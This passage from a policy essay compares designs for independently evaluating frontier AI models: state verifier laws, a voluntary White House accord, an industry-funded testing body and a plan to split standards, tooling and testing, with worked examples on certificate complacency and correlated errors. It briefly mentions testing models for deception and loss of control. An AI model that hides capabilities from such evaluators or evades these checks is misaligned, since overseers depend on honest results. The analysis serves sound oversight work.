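California will approve verifiers but won't require developers to use them, while Illinois will require large developers to undergo an audit but names no body to license the auditors. Developers could combine the two systems by hiring California's verifiers for their Illinois audits, although neither law requires this. Developers free to choose their auditors would also have the same power over them that factories in Gujarat had before the experiment there, when licensed auditors filed many false reports.

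In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for verification and whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This could attract firms that fear lawsuits, but the value of the evidence depends on what the verifier examined. Suppose a verifier approves the receipts model for a firm where a bookkeeper checks every total. If the firm later switches to a newer version and dismisses the bookkeeper, the old approval should carry no weight in court. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply only to the version, users, setting and human checks that the verifier recorded.

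The draft Great American AI Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Small verifiers might not take the work without some protection, because one lawsuit over a disaster could ruin them. But the draft would also protect careless verifiers, so the licensing body would have to punish carelessness. That body would mainly be the American centre, which already has to pay for its own testing out of its $10 million.

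The laws and bills that would require developers to be examined deal with catastrophic risks from the largest ones. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has put forward a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A high threshold avoids hasty bans, but it is hard to prove from a test that a risk is imminent. An evaluator may be able to show that a model gives a novice dangerous help without knowing whether any novice plans to use it.

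### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to prevent their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.

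An auditor could confirm that a model works as intended without measuring what it can do. For example, a model might explain a dangerous laboratory procedure because its designers wanted it to be good at biology. The auditor could correctly find that it works as intended and never measure how much it would help an attacker.

The Accord's enforcement is also weaker than the Illinois law's. A company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty, and AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. President Trump has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The Force might take on the monitoring, but it reports directly to the president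 and his chief of staff, so it would be no more independent of politics than the centre.

The Accord needed no legislation, and an auditor could start work long before the first Illinois audits in 2028. But Kalkar and colleagues think the Accord could devalue independent verification, because companies would keep choosing and paying their own evaluators. That danger is real if customers can't tell an audit under the Accord from a stricter one.

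### Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal on 14 July 2026 for an American standards body for frontier AI. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

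*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes how the testing body Hassabis proposes would work. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required to release a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

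In that later stage the body would have more power over releases than any existing American institution. Developers could not avoid it by withholding consent, as they can with the centre, or wait for a yearly audit. Industry funding could also let it offer salaries closer to what developers pay, which a government institute may be unable to do.

But 30 days is a maximum, and it includes only about 21 working days, barely more than the EU's minimum of 20 for most evaluations. If developers allowed less, the body's staff would be as short of time as many outside evaluators are now. A review before release would also miss models that a company uses only in-house.

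Hassabis runs one of the companies that the body would test, so he presumably knows better than most people how a developer would respond to the proposal. But large companies can withstand a 30-day delay more easily than small ones, so the rule could protect Google from competitors as well as protect the public.

### The case for splitting the work

Nguyen and colleagues think that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but that the proposal leaves five large questions open. Two of the three authors have worked on AI in the American government, Vinh Nguyen at the NSA and Elham Tabassi at NIST.

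The first question about an industry-funded body is how it would stay independent of the companies that fund it. FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokers, requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. But public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so the board may drift away from the public's priorities even while they hold the majority.

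Handling secrets is another difficulty. FINRA's examinations of brokers have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but tests of AI models soon would, because a reliable description of how a model breaks into networks would help anyone trying to do the same. If the intelligence agencies took control, the body could become an extension of them without their usual protections. It could avoid such subjects, but then the United States might learn about a dangerous capability from an enemy.

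Other questions concern legitimacy, access, talent and measurement. Allied governments may not accept an American industry body as a judge of international standards. Companies now grant access one release at a time, and they employ many of the people skilled at testing. Benchmarks become too easy, published results often lack margins of error, and a certificate may describe a model that has since changed.

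Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts, with separate money for each.

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards group | Only sources outside the industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Testing models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Long-term commitments tied to access |

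In this plan, a developer that agreed to fund the system would also have to commit to several years of access, including access to unreleased models. It could not quietly drop one commitment and keep the other. The plan also calls for a small security-cleared group to pass on intelligence that could improve the tests, without letting the government write them.

Dividing the labour limits the influence of industry money better than a carefully chosen board would. A company that pays for a shared harness gains little influence over the conclusions if other people decide what to test, run the harness and interpret the results. The harness still needs checking because its design can favour one company's models, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

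Companies that build evaluation tools can easily end up setting the standard as well. In a recent case, NVIDIA and Microsoft developed Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for testing and reducing the risks of AI models, which NVIDIA launched on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the set includes a list of risks written by the two companies, which the ranking company Artificial Analysis has built into its own safety index. Anyone can inspect the tools, and using them may save smaller evaluators months of work. But under Nguyen and colleagues' plan, companies would help build the measuring instruments and others would decide what to measure, whereas NVIDIA and Microsoft have done both.

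The plan also has weaknesses. RAND does much of its work for the American government, so it would be more independent of AI companies than of the state. Pairing it with a civil liberties group might help, though the two could disagree about what to publish. No one outside the industry has yet offered to fund the standards. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on one benchmark on one day. A sound process makes a company's statements more believable, but people deciding whether a model could help an attacker still need dated results for that model.

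### A comparison

| | Government institute | Licensed verifiers | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement in Britain and America; by law in the EU | Audits compulsory in Illinois from 2028; mostly voluntary elsewhere | By agreement at first, later a condition of release |
| Independence from companies | Good for money; weaker where companies can refuse access | Poor if the company chooses and pays; good if a separate fund does | Poor unless others set the standards and run the tests |
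| Independence from government | Poor; politicians control its budget and leadership | Fair; the state can withdraw a licence | Fair; a public agency supervises it |
| Skill | Strong on national security; the American centre is short of money | Varied; no accepted test of competence yet | Could pay well, but staff may come from the companies and return to them |
| Speed | Can test before release; may publish late or never | Yearly or twice-yearly audits could miss releases | A result within 30 days, perhaps too soon for new tests |
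| Legitimacy | Answerable to elected politicians, but may lack trust abroad | Popular in surveys; depends on how strict the licences are | Doubtful with the public and with allied governments |

The ratings for independence, skill and legitimacy are judgements, and the details of a design can change them. The EU AI Office and the American centre are both government institutes, but a developer can refuse evaluation only by the American centre. Similarly, a licensed verifier is more independent if an independent committee chooses it than if the developer can drop it after a bad report.

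The evidence on legitimacy comes mainly from American surveys. Kalkar and colleagues report that 67% of respondents to a Fathom survey had a positive impression of independent verification. Fathom campaigns for such verification, and respondents who had only just heard of the idea may not hold firm views on it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards for developers even if AI progressed more slowly. This shows support for compulsory checks, but not which type of body people would trust to carry them out.

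These institutions can also work together. Respondents to another survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues rated a mix of verifiers and other mechanisms at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms. A government institute with legal powers seems best for testing hacking and weapons capabilities, where testers need secret information and may have to overrule a reluctant company. Verifiers could handle the much larger number of ordinary uses, from screening job applicants to totalling receipts. Companies could pay for tools that both the institute and the verifiers would use.

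### Capture by companies or by politicians

An overseer in any of these forms can come to favour the companies it examines. The risk is most obvious when the overseer depends on their money, but public funding doesn't remove it, because a government that sees AI as a race with China has its own reasons to want good news about American models. AP's critics fear that political control will serve the industry in this way.

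Defenders of a government institute can reply that voters can remove politicians and that legislators can ask awkward questions, as members of Congress did about the missing reports. But voters and legislators can respond only if they notice that something is missing. A law could require the institute to publish, by a fixed date, a short result for every model it tests, with an outside panel deciding on any exception. Fixed terms for directors would also help, because a director whom the government can fire within days has little freedom to publish bad news.

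Kalkar and colleagues propose banning verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also want one body, which need not be part of the government, to decide who qualifies as a verifier, and a separately governed fund to assign and pay verifiers. A company that wanted to influence an evaluation would then have to win over several groups. This arrangement would add bureaucracy, and the field may have too few skilled people to fill all the posts.

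### When a pass does harm

A certificate can lead people to take less care. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, that evaluators detect it 70% of the time, and that developers hold back every model that fails. Suppose also that customers' own precautions fail in 20% of cases where a model is dangerous. The chance of harm from a new model is then

Without evaluation: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

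With evaluation: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6%

If customers trust the certificate so much that their precautions now fail 80% of the time, the chance becomes

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4%

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluation that catches most dangerous models makes everyone slightly less safe. Evaluation helps unless people relax their precautions more than the test justifies. Here it stops helping once customers' precautions fail more than about two-thirds of the time.

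The usual reply is that the certificate should state its limits. Nguyen and colleagues want the new body to say plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This will help careful readers, but many customers will see only that a product has passed. Publishing findings that customers have to match to their own use would be safer than giving a single pass mark. A hospital would then have to check whether the model had been tested on its kind of patient, and might find that it hadn't been.

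Weak certificates also compete with strong ones, because a company that can choose between an audit under the Accord and a stricter voluntary one will be tempted by the easier audit. Illinois avoids this for large developers by making the audit compulsory, although those developers may still look for a lenient auditor.

### A single target for spies

Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every leading model to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. A foreign intelligence service that infiltrated it could learn what several companies' unreleased models can do, where their safeguards fail and which weaknesses the testers have missed.

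Spreading the work among many verifiers would limit what spies could learn from one break-in, but it would also give them more organisations to attack, some with only a few staff. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that designates verifiers check their security and personnel first. A small firm might pass such a check and still be unable to defend itself against a foreign government.

It helps more to reduce what any evaluator holds, mainly by leaving the models on the developers' own computers. The most sensitive results, such as a working method for attacking a power station, could stay with the small cleared group that Nguyen and colleagues propose. A central body set up this way would still know a great deal, but a thief could not copy every company's models from its servers. The objection therefore applies mainly to how the body stores information, and is a weaker argument against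 having a central body.

### One mistake that spreads everywhere

If everyone relies on one body, its mistakes affect everyone. Suppose that 20 models need testing in a year and that any evaluator has a 10% chance of an unnoticed fault that makes all its results wrong. With one central body, there is a 10% chance that all 20 findings are wrong. With five independent verifiers testing four models each, the chance that all 20 are wrong is

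0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one verifier has a fault is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The average number of wrong findings is two for both the central body and the verifiers. The central body makes mistakes in fewer years, but then there are no correct results for comparison. The verifiers make mistakes more often, but these are easier to spot if anyone compares their work.

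The example assumes that the verifiers' faults are unrelated, but they would be related if all five used the shared tools that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Shared tools also make results comparable, so the best arrangement is probably to test every model with a common harness and have a second team retest a random sample with its own.

Someone must also check completed evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a system like the one for American financial auditors. The body that licenses verifiers would review a random sample of evaluations, along with some that had high stakes and some that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it seriously deficient. Verifiers with serious or repeated failures would get no new work from it. The same review could apply to a government institute if someone outside the institute carried it out.

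### Adding scored forecasts

None of these designs includes scored forecasting as a standard part of the work. The laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues compare deal with audits, designation and registration. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention forecasts in their account of Hassabis's proposal or in their own plan. NIST's presentation covers evaluations, guidelines and the tracking of competition with China, but no dated probabilities to be scored later. AISI comes closest with its trends in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, but a trend can be scored as a forecast only if it comes with a date and a probability.

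This is a serious gap because most of the decisions concern future models. A company building a data centre, or a government planning its defences against hacking, needs to know what models will probably do next year. An evaluator who has seen several unreleased models may have a valuable opinion, but without a record of her earlier predictions, nobody can tell how much to trust it.

Adding forecasts would require little new access. At each of the FRONTIER AI Act's six-monthly audits, the evaluators, some of the developer's staff and a few experienced forecasters could privately give probabilities for the results of the next one. A question might be "At the next audit, will this developer's best model complete the whole simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens?" After that audit, someone who hadn't made a forecast would calculate the Brier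 scores.

If six developers each had two audits a year, with five questions per audit, every participant could make 60 forecasts a year, which is enough for a start but not for firm conclusions. Suppose an evaluator gave a 70% chance to 15 of those events and 12 happened, or 80%. Even if she were perfectly calibrated, luck would typically move her result about 12 percentage points from 70%. Questions about the same advances in AI also tend to come out the same way, so it might take several years to tell the best forecasters from the rest.

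The people who make forecasts should not run the tests that settle them. An evaluator who had given a model a 5% chance of success might stop improving her harness too early, without meaning to protect her score. Someone other than the evaluators should also write the forecasting questions, because evaluators could choose easy ones and build up an impressive record.

A forecast about an unreleased model can reveal a company's secrets and affect its share price. The organisers could keep such forecasts sealed until the model was on sale, and deposit a dated copy with an outside body so that nobody could change them. For dangerous abilities, they might publish only the forecasters' scores, so that readers would learn who had judged well but not what the model could do.

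The forecasts could also help regulators decide when to test. If the panel gave a 40% chance that a developer's next model would cross a danger threshold before the yearly audit in Illinois, a regulator would have good reason to ask for an earlier audit. An institute would need a few people to write questions, keep records and publish scores. A state could require verifiers to take part as a condition of their licence. All this would cost little compared with the tests. It may be harder to persuade officials and companies to let the public see how often they are wrong.
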